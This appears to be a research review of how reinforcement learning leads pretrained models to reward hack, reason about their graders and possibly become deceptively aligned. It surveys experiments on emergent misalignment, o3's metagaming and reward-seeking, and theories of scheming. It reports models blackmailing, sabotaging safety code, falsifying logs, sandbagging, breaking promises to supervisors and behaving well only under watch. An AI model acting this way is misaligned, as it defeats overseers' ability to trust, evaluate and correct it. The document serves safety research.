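Habits can also spread to behaviour that earns no reward in training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of certain exploits through invented documents or hints in the prompt. They then applied RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training whose graders were vulnerable to those exploits. The models learned to use the exploits, then went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and strategically behaved well to protect their own goals.

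According to the forum report on the two open models, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting its Claude models to discover exploits without documents or hints. One would expect this if the models almost never tried exploits. Once they had the knowledge, there were attempts for RL to reinforce.

This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a simple way to limit it, called *inoculation prompting*. When they stated in the RL prompt that exploiting the grader was acceptable, the model still learned to exploit it but did not become more broadly misaligned.

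In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available exploits in the prompt. By the end of training, the models that had learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. They then measured wider misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system. In the other, a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

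Models began to misbehave more at about the time they learned to exploit the tests. But models whose prompts had permitted the exploits learned the same ones and misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned them. Both groups received the same reward, so reward alone didn't determine what spread.

Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to being a bad AI system. If so, practising the exploit also strengthens everything else the model associates with it, while permission to use the exploit makes it compatible with being a good assistant. Pretraining supplies facts about graders, and on this account it also supplies the associations that affect where a habit spreads.

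The researchers then tried giving the model permission to reward hack before RL began. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This technique, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, gives a model a belief by training it on documents written as if the belief were true. The model seemed to adopt the new view, since it defended it even when the researchers challenged it.

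But after RL, these models misbehaved more than those that had received no permission. Their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 (higher is worse), compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Part of the difference was present before RL, because the documents had already made the model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system, but the gap remained when the researchers left out that scenario.

In another experiment, the documents did affect what the model learned. They described systems that exploit their rewards as *consequentialist*, meaning that the systems judge actions by their outcomes. After RL taught the model to exploit the tests, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override one from pretraining. Their conclusion is tentative because they used one model, one training environment and four or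 five runs per condition.

Developers who want to control what an agent takes into account may be misled if they rely on what it says. For example, a developer could train a coding agent on documents explaining that it need not think about who scores its work. The agent might agree when asked, but RL might still teach it to think about the scorers.

### When the habit depends on the setting

A habit can also spread without ordinary tests detecting it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a prompt asked for the answer in a format resembling code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

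Giving a model permission to behave badly during training had a similar lasting effect. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt saying that it was a model that gives such answers. The training looked harmless, but when the same prompt appeared later, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 22% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if it had written them itself. The lower figure is probably more relevant to RL, which also trains a model on its own attempts, though none of these experiments used RL.

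*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a possible reason. If the prompt already makes a behaviour likely, training needs to change the model less to produce it, so there is less pressure to adopt the behaviour everywhere. The model may learn to show it only when something in the prompt triggers it. The paper's experiments also used ordinary fine-tuning, not RL.

Not every study finds wider misbehaviour, or finds that permission prevents it. The two open models in the forum report scored close to zero on the tests from Anthropic's study, even though they had learned to reward hack frequently. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from permission. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect of narrow fine-tuning is sensitive to minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned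 model almost immediately, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some think that training strengthens a misaligned character already present in the model, some think that the model responds to the intentions its training data implies, and some think that the training process itself is responsible. These explanations would lead to different predictions about how far the habit spreads. If a character spreads, a model might start paying attention to overseers because it has come to resemble the scheming AI systems it has read about. If implied intentions matter more, a developer could limit the spread by explaining the training task better.

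### One fact or a general habit?

Suppose RL rewards the coding agent for patches that pass hidden tests. It might learn to check empty invoices, to ask what the hidden tests contain, or to ask how someone will judge its work. All three habits could earn the same reward on these bugs but would lead to very different behaviour when someone asks the agent to write a report for a manager. Checking empty invoices is useless there. Asking how someone will judge the work would lead the agent to use what it has read about managers, even if no manager appeared in RL training.

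For an agent trained from scratch, the general habit would be much less useful on a new task, because the agent would have no knowledge of managers to apply. A pretrained agent already has the knowledge and lacks only the tendency to use it. So RL may widen what the agent considers by teaching it to look beyond the task, without teaching it about each person and institution separately. The earlier comparison counted each fact's benefit on the training task, but a general habit could also bring in facts that didn't help on that task.

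This is a serious possibility because, in one successful run of the puzzle, the model applied the lesson even to an obstacle on which it had never tried the alternative tool. The forum experiment is a reason not to assume it, because the models there learned many exploits and often failed to look for new ones. Which result better predicts an agent's behavior probably depends on whether its training tasks reward asking the same question each time, such as who will check the work, or learning many unrelated tricks.

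None of these experiments measured scope directly, and reward hacking is an imperfect substitute for it. The model that cheated most often in Khalifa and colleagues' study relied almost entirely on one method, which a model can repeat without considering who wrote the check or why. Testing whether RL widens what an agent considers when it plans requires examining its reasoning as well as its successful cheats, so researchers have started to study reasoning about graders in checkpoints from OpenAI's training runs.

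## Does reinforcement learning teach agents to plan around their graders?

Reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to plan around its grader, in the training run that researchers have examined most closely. As training progressed, o3 reasoned more often about what might be scoring or watching it, and its beliefs about the grader influenced its actions more. It is less certain how far this holds for other models and how much of it depends on pretraining.

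### Thinking about the grader unprompted

In tabletop games, *metagaming* means choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the game. For example, a player might trust a suspicious innkeeper because the person running the game has obviously prepared the innkeeper's long speech in advance. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task as presented. This reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

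Researchers studied checkpoints from a part of o3's training that used RL to improve its capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. They gave the checkpoints hard engineering tasks and alignment tests designed to tempt a model to misbehave. One of these tests sets an impossible software task and checks whether the model submits a patch that it falsely claims completes the task. A late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer and detect how it had bypassed the requirements. The coding agent with the invoice bug might reason in much the same way.

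At the start of this part of training, the model said in 2% of its responses to alignment tests that it might be in such a test. By the end, it said so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. On the engineering tasks this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

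When Schoen and Nitishinskaya asked checkpoints directly whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, later checkpoints were not significantly better at telling. They cautiously suggest that RL changed how readily the model thinks about tests rather than its ability to recognise them. If so, the model's attended scope grew while its available knowledge stayed about the same.

In a test where the model must report readings that exceed a legal limit, and can falsify them, metagaming rose steadily across checkpoints while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. The rise in this test is therefore probably not explained by later checkpoints reasoning at greater length and so mentioning more of everything.

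Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming), the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a control version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation rose significantly during training only in the first version. Both versions mention evaluation and deployment, so the model wasn't just reacting to those words. Ho and colleagues' formula for what is worth considering may explain this. In the control version, the model should answer correctly whether it cares about the questions or about deployment, so thinking about the evaluation wouldn't change its plan.

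Misbehaviour didn't necessarily increase with metagaming. In another test, the model privately answers a survey that will decide what powers it gets later, then has to give a copy to a safety board that rejects power-seeking answers. Over training, the model reasoned more about whether anyone would compare the two sets of answers, but it falsified the copy at a high rate from the start, with no significant net change. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also didn't find the villainous persona seen in emergent misalignment. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments, so a model can start to think about graders without first learning to exploit them.

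The model's vocabulary hints at where this thinking came from. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for oversight outside the task. Across five of the tests, it also mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. Redwood Research is a small AI safety organisation, and the model is unlikely to have learned its name from scores on coding problems. It probably learned the name from text, and RL then made it more likely to use what it had read.

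### After alignment training

OpenAI gave o3 safety and alignment training before releasing it. The released model's metagaming was slightly lower than the late checkpoint's in one test, almost gone in another and more than twice as common in a third:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible software task | 62.1% → 58.3% | no figures given |
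| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The model may have improved on the log test because it learned to value honesty for its own sake, or because it learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. They also point out that a model can get through alignment training by revising its prediction of what the training rewards, without changing its values.

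Researchers rarely see metagaming in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged it, and confirmed it by hand, in about 0.01% of a sample of recent internal conversations with its coding agent Codex. The figure for ChatGPT, which came from a different model, was about 0.03% of turns. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. These rates include only metagaming that the model wrote down and the filter caught, but they suggest that habits from training appear much less often when a conversation doesn't resemble a test.

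### Giving every checkpoint the same beliefs

A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or discuss the grader at length and then ignore it, so counting its written thoughts about the grader can mislead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore measured behaviour instead, using four checkpoints from the same o3 run.

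They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Their method is an elaborate form of Dennett's test for scope: change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. They chose beliefs about coding style, where neither option is better. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in one compact line, called a list comprehension, or with an ordinary loop. The experiment works as follows:

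1. The researchers describe an invented world in which the grader prefers comprehensions while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. They also describe the reverse.
2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents explain what each authority wants but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model in the experiment might just imitate that.
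3. The researchers take two copies of a checkpoint and train each on the documents from one of the worlds.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let $R$ be the rate at which a copy uses style $f$. The *grader gap* is the difference between the copy that believes the grader *G* wants $f$ and the other authority *D* doesn't, and the copy that believes the reverse:

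$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with the other authority, and about zero if it ignores both.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader wants may infer that everyone else wants it too. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. If the documents say the authorities disagree, the model can't please both.

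Højmark and colleagues compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation in all six possible pairs. They trained 36 copies of every checkpoint, or 144 in total, to cover three style choices and two directions for each pair. They measured most gaps in *log-odds*, which give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%.

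Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over each of the other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although users probably gained a little relative to EU law. So the model hadn't just become more obedient to every authority it had read about. The growth in the grader's advantage was clear on short Python exercises but uncertain on a set of longer ones. In a test that combined coding with moral dilemmas, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

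### Knowing it and thinking of it

The documents give every checkpoint the same information, so the early checkpoint's smaller gap doesn't come from a lack of exposure to the grader's preference. To check that it had also learned the information, Højmark and colleagues asked about it directly. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly, and recall of the other authorities' preferences didn't systematically improve with training.

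The checkpoints differed in what they brought up without being asked. On ten of the coding tests, among the fifth of responses with the longest reasoning, about 1% of the early checkpoint's responses mentioned what the documents had taught it, compared with 11% of the late checkpoint's. On the four other tests, these mentions were almost entirely about the grader, and the models hardly ever considered what users, leadership or the EU wanted. This is the clearest evidence so far that RL can widen what a model takes into account while what it knows stays the same.

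The late checkpoint might only consider the grader more often, or it might also give the grader's preferences more weight when it does. To find out, the researchers looked only at responses whose reasoning correctly recalled a preference from the documents. The gap still grew, which suggests that the preferences also gained weight. But on each of the ten tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses met this condition, so this part of the evidence is weak.

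### A promise to a supervisor

Because using the wrong kind of loop harms nobody, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with documents about honesty. In one world, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership insists on finishing the task at all costs. The model then faces a coding task that it can complete only with a restricted tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

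| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one response the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word. It promised not to use the tool, but then used it.

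The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards completion therefore changed little, while documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it keep the promise most of the time. It had probably already assumed that the grader rewarded completion. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect this happened because both sets discuss honesty a great deal. In the log-falsification test, the gap between the effects of the two sets was also small early in training and large later.

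The late checkpoint kept its promises because of its beliefs about the grader, and it could break them if those beliefs changed. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might therefore trust the checkpoint by mistake.

### Does the gap measure the right thing?

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the extra training had moved it towards users.

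They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood's independent impression was that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b much more strongly. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so a narrow trick such as editing the test file can't explain the larger gap. Training on exploitable tests seems to have taught at least one of the models to take graders' wishes into account more generally.

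The results were different when the researchers stated in the prompt which authority preferred which style, instead of training the models on documents. The models often ignored the statement unless they were also prompted to think about it. When they considered it, both o3 checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one didn't do so consistently more than the early one. For some positions in the prompt, the early checkpoint favoured the grader more. The order of the checkpoints also varied across five other prompt-based tests.

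Højmark and colleagues trust the results from the documents over those from the prompts, partly because the documents show the increase they expected, but that won't persuade anyone who didn't already expect it. Their other reasons are better. Stating a conflict between authorities can lead a model to treat the prompt as a test, and it may then choose whatever the tester seems to want. With GPT-5.5, a newer model, adding a single line to the prompt turned a clear preference for the grader into a slight preference against it. The late o3 checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gap in the prompt version regardless of any preference about graders. Still, the claim that reward-seeking grew during training depends heavily on one of the two methods.

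The researchers also had to revise the documents and the training many times before that method worked reliably, so if a new model showed no gap, it might only mean that the method had failed. They didn't check broadly for side effects of the extra training. Most of the tasks were short, and the models were less likely to use their new beliefs in more complex ones.

### Habit or pursuit?

A writer on an AI alignment forum distinguishes reflexes learned through reward from flexible pursuit of reward. One of his examples is an annoying habit that persists in ordinary use: a model may keep making its work look more successful than it is, even when it is convinced that the user dislikes this. An agent that was planning to please its judge would stop. On this view, the habit was useful in training, and the model continues it in situations where it serves no purpose.

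The coding agent's habit of checking empty invoices could be one of these reflexes. They surely exist, and they explain why it is hard to talk a model out of some behaviour that looks aimed at a grader. But they can't explain the results with documents. Before reading the documents, the late checkpoint had no reason to think that a grader preferred single quotes, and its style changed when its belief did. The writer accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, but argues that how often they do so depends on the setting. The low rates of metagaming in deployment are consistent with this.

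Researchers who had worked on o3's metagaming also described a toy environment on the forum. The prompt asks for either an odd or an even number, but also contains a hint that the grader rewards the other kind. The model followed the hint more often as RL went on. The late checkpoint followed it more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3, regardless of how the researchers worded the instructions. Renaming the reward in the hint didn't remove the effect. When they wrote the hint in a programming language known for being almost unreadable, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

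The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In some of those cases it decided that the threat of review was a bluff. This is more flexible than a reflex, but the prompt itself supplies the information about the grader, so the environment shows how the model uses that information and not whether it would have thought of the grader by itself. The researchers also warn that the model's choices are hard to interpret because it considers nearly every possible reading of the prompt.

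### What lies outside the task?

The same writer disputes the definition of metagaming, which refers to oversight outside "the narrative of the scenario". He asks what that narrative is supposed to be, since any capable model will consider where the text it receives came from. If the person who wrote the prompt had a boundary in mind but never stated it, he argues, the model isn't at fault for crossing it.

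One of the researchers replied that the concept needs a better definition but that many cases are clear. If a model decides not to cheat on an engineering task because a monitor might be watching, and the task never mentioned one, the model has brought in something from outside the task. Another participant argued that models should learn to judge which boundaries people intend, and ask when they can't tell.

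The objection is a good argument against treating all metagaming as misbehaviour. A careful engineer would also wonder what an unseen test might check, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say that metagaming does no harm in itself. The objection is weaker against the finding that the model's scope grew. Wherever one draws the boundary, later checkpoints reasoned about graders and monitors more often than earlier ones, and the contrastive experiment doesn't use the boundary at all.

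### Beyond one training run

Overlapping teams made all the measurements across training, using a single o3 run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that metagaming also increased in OpenAI's more recent runs. They also saw reasoning about reward increase when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though they haven't studied this in depth.

Højmark and colleagues summarise related findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. During Claude Opus 4.8's RL training, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how exploitable they were, and this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's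 internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. These results partly answer the worry about relying on written reasoning, since they don't require a model to write anything. But they show awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their work.

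The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, but it doesn't show which stage of training caused this motivation.

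### No agent trained from scratch

Every model in these experiments had already been pretrained, so the results show that RL increased the use of knowledge about graders, but not that the increase required pretraining. If Cohen and colleagues are right, a sufficiently advanced agent might not need pretraining. A direct comparison would need an agent trained from scratch, which couldn't read the documents or explain its reasoning in words.

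The contrastive experiment does show something that an agent limited to its own experience couldn't do. The documents told the late checkpoint that the grader liked single quotes, and it began to use them without ever having earned a reward for doing so. Once RL has taught a pretrained model to consider its grader, anything it has read about graders can affect its plans immediately. (Training on thousands of documents about one preference does make that preference unusually prominent, so a fact that a model met once in pretraining would probably have less effect.)

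None of this shows why a model seeks the grader's approval. Approval may be its final goal, or a way to protect some other goal from being trained away, which would be deceptive alignment. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, because in both cases the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader as long as it thinks there is one.

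## Does early knowledge of people and training make deceptive alignment more or less likely?

In *deceptive alignment*, a model whose goal differs from the one its trainers intend behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goal later. If the coding agent were deceptively aligned, it might care most about getting its own code onto as many computers as possible. It would fix the invoice bug properly, because a bad patch would lead its developers to change the agent, and it would wait until they no longer could. Early knowledge makes deceptive alignment less likely in one respect, because training can direct the model towards what its developers want before it has a goal of its own. But a model that does form a lasting goal of its own already knows a good deal about how to protect that goal.

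### The original sequence

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term. The *base goal* is the one that training is meant to instil, and a *proxy goal* is a different goal that produces similar behaviour in training. On their account, a model with a proxy goal becomes deceptive only if all of the following hold:

- Its goal extends past the next update to its parameters, so it cares about what later versions of itself will do.
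- It understands that training favours the base goal, and has some idea of what that goal is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because it can put a stop to it.

They illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will do the task five times, and only the first two are training. If it heads for B during training, an update makes it prefer A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, nobody changes it, and it can reach B three times.

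A model might start with a proxy because training improves it in small steps, so parts that help straight away tend to develop before parts that depend on others. Caring about a proxy takes fewer parts than also understanding how the proxy relates to the base goal. Humans are the standard example. Early humans had no way of learning about DNA, so they evolved desires for food and company, not a desire to spread their genes. To see a reason to avoid stubbing its toe, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chances of reproducing in twenty years.

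In a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger gave the events an order:

1. Early in training, the model learns a proxy. For example, an agent in a video game learns to go right, because the gold coin is always on the right.
2. The model learns about the world, including its own training, before its proxies become accurate. It now understands what its trainers want better than it acts on that understanding.
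3. Training can close this gap by turning the proxy into a long-term goal. A model that wants gold coins forever will work out that it should do what its trainers want for now.
4. After that, any long-term goal produces the same good behaviour, so training no longer corrects the goal.

Hubinger's best guess was that this would happen by default.

### Knowledge that comes first

The 2019 paper distinguishes two ways for a model to take in the base goal. Training can make it the model's own goal, or the model can learn about it as a fact, usually from what it observes. A footnote adds that training might also install information about the base goal without making it part of the model's own goal, for example as an expectation about which tasks it will face. Pretraining does something similar, because a base model learns a great deal about what people want from AI systems without acquiring any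 particular goal of providing it.

Hubinger and colleagues thought such knowledge could lead to either alignment or deception. Training can aim a model at its own understanding of what the trainers want only if it already has that understanding. But they expected a model with this understanding to become deceptive if it also met the other conditions for deceptive alignment, and most of the training pressure to change its goal would then disappear. Hubinger's talk compares the two outcomes to two people who follow the Bible. Martin Luther studies it because he wants to do what it asks, while Blaise Pascal studies it just as closely but only to stay out of hell.

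In the 2019 account, the outcome depends partly on how fast the model works out the base goal compared with how fast training changes the model's own goal. Pretraining gives the model a large head start in working out the base goal. It also makes the last of the three conditions easier to meet. Hubinger and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to discover through exploration that the threat of modification might end, but pretraining data includes descriptions of companies training models and then releasing them.

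The race matters only if the model already has a goal to protect, and a base model may not have one. In the talk, Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone wouldn't produce deceptive models, since predicting text is a simple enough goal to learn without elaborate proxies. He expected deception to be more likely once developers trained models for something complicated, such as human approval. He also expected models to learn about the world before they had good proxies, and pointed out that developers use far more computation for pretraining than for later training.

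### The argument that pretraining reverses the order

An essay posted on a forum in 2023 starts from much the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. Its author puts the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default at under 1%, for AI systems powerful enough to transform society. He assumes that developers will pretrain these systems and then train them with human feedback on many kinds of task. A deceptive model would need four properties: goals about the outside world, goals that reach beyond the current episode, an understanding of the base goal, and *situational awareness*, which here includes knowing how its actions affect its own updates. The argument depends on when each one develops:

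1. Pretraining teaches a model what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical limits, because text is full of both.
2. Pretraining doesn't give the model long-term goals. It scores each predicted token separately, so a model gains nothing by predicting one token badly to do better on a later one.
3. When later training makes the model pursue goals, aiming it at a concept it already has takes less change than building a separate proxy.
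4. Wherever a proxy would lead to different actions from the base goal, it earns less reward, so training corrects it.
5. By the time the model has goals that reach beyond the episode, it is already pursuing the base goal as it understands it, and has nothing to hide.

The model's understanding doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the coding agent wants to follow instructions within ethical limits but is wrong about some of the limits. It can't be pretending, because it doesn't know that its goal differs from the one its trainers have in mind. Its mistakes lower its reward, so training improves its concept of those limits. An agent that wants paperclips could have the same flawed concept and use it to predict what its trainers want to see.

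The argument is strongest as an answer to the 2019 explanation of proxies. Humans learned about genes long after their desires had evolved, whereas the coding agent read about honest work before anyone gave it a bug to fix. Because the agent already has the understanding that a better goal depends on, there is less reason to expect a crude proxy to develop first. None of the objections below removes this advantage, although several limit what can be concluded from it.

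The essay also doesn't cover settings with little pretraining data, such as some robotics. More importantly, it excludes models that seek reward for its own sake, which it treats as a separate danger. These models aren't deceptively aligned, because doing well in training is already their goal. The late o3 checkpoint, whose honesty depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, may well belong in this group.

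### What a base model already has

The least convincing premise is that situational awareness is unlikely to develop in pretraining. The essay's author reasons that web pages contain almost no information about the situation of the model reading them, and that knowing it is in training wouldn't help the model predict the next word. A reader replied that even GPT-3 probably had the relevant facts, because its training data included explanations of how developers update models. Hubinger had similarly argued that a model has to know how training works to predict the text of machine-learning papers.

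The essay's author agreed about the facts but thought a model would need further training to apply them to itself. On this view, the knowledge is available but outside the attended scope. Berglund and colleagues' experiments with invented chatbots support that distinction, and so does Hubinger's view that language models in 2022 knew about training without realising they were in it. But the step from having this knowledge to using it seems smaller now than in 2023, because o3's RL suggests that ordinary capability training can teach a model to use such facts, perhaps while its goals are still forming.

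Another reply argued that people make long-term plans, flatter their employers and hide their motives, and that a model has to learn how they do this to predict human writing. The commenter imagined asking an actor to play a harmless, helpful assistant and then asking what the character is thinking but not saying. The actor could plausibly describe a mildly deceptive assistant. He estimated at least an 80% chance, in each training run, that a model would come up with something like this near the start of training on human feedback. He was less sure whether further training would strengthen or weaken it.

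That 80% is only a guess, but the reply exposes a gap in the argument about tokens. Scoring each token separately gives the predictor no long-term goal, but the predictor can still learn to portray characters who have one. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such portrayals can affect an assistant's answers. Even so, a secretly disloyal character that fixes the bug gets no more reward than a loyal one that fixes it equally well, so RL doesn't directly favour the disloyal character, though it may not remove it either.

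### How well must it understand the goal?

Another participant asked how much understanding of the base goal is enough. If a model has only a rough idea of that goal when it starts to pursue goals, it might keep the rough version permanently. For example, it could start with a vague idea of reward over the next hour or so and later learn the exact definition from a textbook. It would adopt the exact definition only if its goal had been "reward, whatever that turns out to mean" all along.

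The author replied that the model needn't represent its goal that way. Refining the concept the model is already pursuing improves the score immediately, while a small step towards a separate, more accurate concept does not, so training should refine the existing one.

Hubinger's talk gives a reason to doubt this. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother, and learning more about mothers won't change what it follows. The coding agent might similarly aim to satisfy the reviewer. It would then fix most bugs properly, and it could fully understand that the company wants correct invoices without caring about invoices itself. Training can correct this only if it includes cases where satisfying the reviewer and fixing the invoice require different patches. If every reviewer has the same blind spot, either there are no such cases or the wrong patch gets the higher reward.

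That second possibility is common. The people who rate a model's answers sometimes score pleasing falsehoods above unwelcome truths. A model could end up aiming for high ratings because it understood its raters so well from the start. The essay doesn't count this as deceptive alignment, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped that early understanding would lead to honest work.

Another objection, like the one about the reward button, is that a model can know the base goal without pursuing it. The reply is that training will teach the model to pursue it, given enough cases where the proxy and the base goal call for different actions. This is reasonable as long as the model acts on its proxy in those cases. But once it has learned to act as its trainers wish for strategic reasons, it takes the actions the base goal calls for, and training has nothing to correct. So it matters a great deal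 when the model's goals develop.

### Does the order matter at all?

The argument from order assumes that the route a model takes through training affects the final model, which Hubinger calls *high path dependence*. With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on roughly the same simple solution wherever they start, so a good start offers little protection. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. The small puzzle agents learned to switch tools in some runs but not in others, which is evidence for high path dependence, although only in a toy setting.

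If training does favour the simplest solution, Hubinger expected that solution to be a deceptive model. An aligned model has to contain a specification of what its trainers want, which may be complicated, whereas a deceptive one needs only a simple long-term goal and can work out the rest while it runs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on this kind of deception, responds that both models need detailed concepts of honesty and reward anyway, so the deceptive model can be simpler only in how it connects a concept to its motives. Pretraining supports this response because it supplies those concepts before either kind of goal exists. The deceptive model also has to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, and Carlsmith guessed that this burden outweighs the benefit of being simpler.

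Carlsmith nevertheless put the chance of such scheming at about 25%, assuming a somewhat better than human-level model that has coherent goals and is aware of its situation. The essay's figure of under 1% doesn't assume those properties, which explains part of the gap. Neither figure is based on a measured rate, and the essay gives no probabilities for its separate steps. A reader who tried to supply them came up with "totally unsure", "maybe low" and "high", and concluded that the product was unclear but probably above 1%.

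### When does the lasting goal appear?

Carlsmith distinguishes goals that stay within the episode from *beyond-episode goals*, which concern what happens after the period that training rewards. He describes three ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal that makes it scheme:

| How the goal arises | Example | Can training remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| By accident, before situational awareness | The model wants gold coins forever, without knowing that there are other episodes | Often, because it will openly give up reward now for more coins later |
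| By accident, after situational awareness | A scientific model that understands its training comes to want to learn all it can about the universe | Less reliably, because it may hide the preference |
| Because it improves training performance | Training turns curiosity about the current task into lasting curiosity, and the model behaves well to protect it | Less reliably, for the same reason |

The accidental routes are plausible because goals don't automatically have time limits. A model trained to solve a mathematics problem in five minutes may still have the goal of solving it after the time is up. But such a goal lowers the model's reward whenever the model acts on it. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging future generations to solve the problem, it scores badly and training changes it.

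Before a model is situationally aware, developers can provoke such mistakes on purpose by offering it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and penalising it for waiting. Once the model is situationally aware, it may recognise the purpose of the offer and take the coins now. By this reasoning, pretraining weakens a useful safeguard, because the model has the relevant facts before RL begins. However, Carlsmith notes that the method could still work on a model that is aware of its situation but hasn't started to plan around it. Developers may therefore be able to correct a model's goals easily until it begins to use what it knows about training. If that use grows during RL, as it did for o3, these tests are probably more useful early in RL than later.

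In the remaining route, described in Hubinger's talk, training creates the lasting goal because it leads to better performance. This route requires situational awareness, so here too pretraining supplies something the model would otherwise have to learn. The difficulty is that training makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance.

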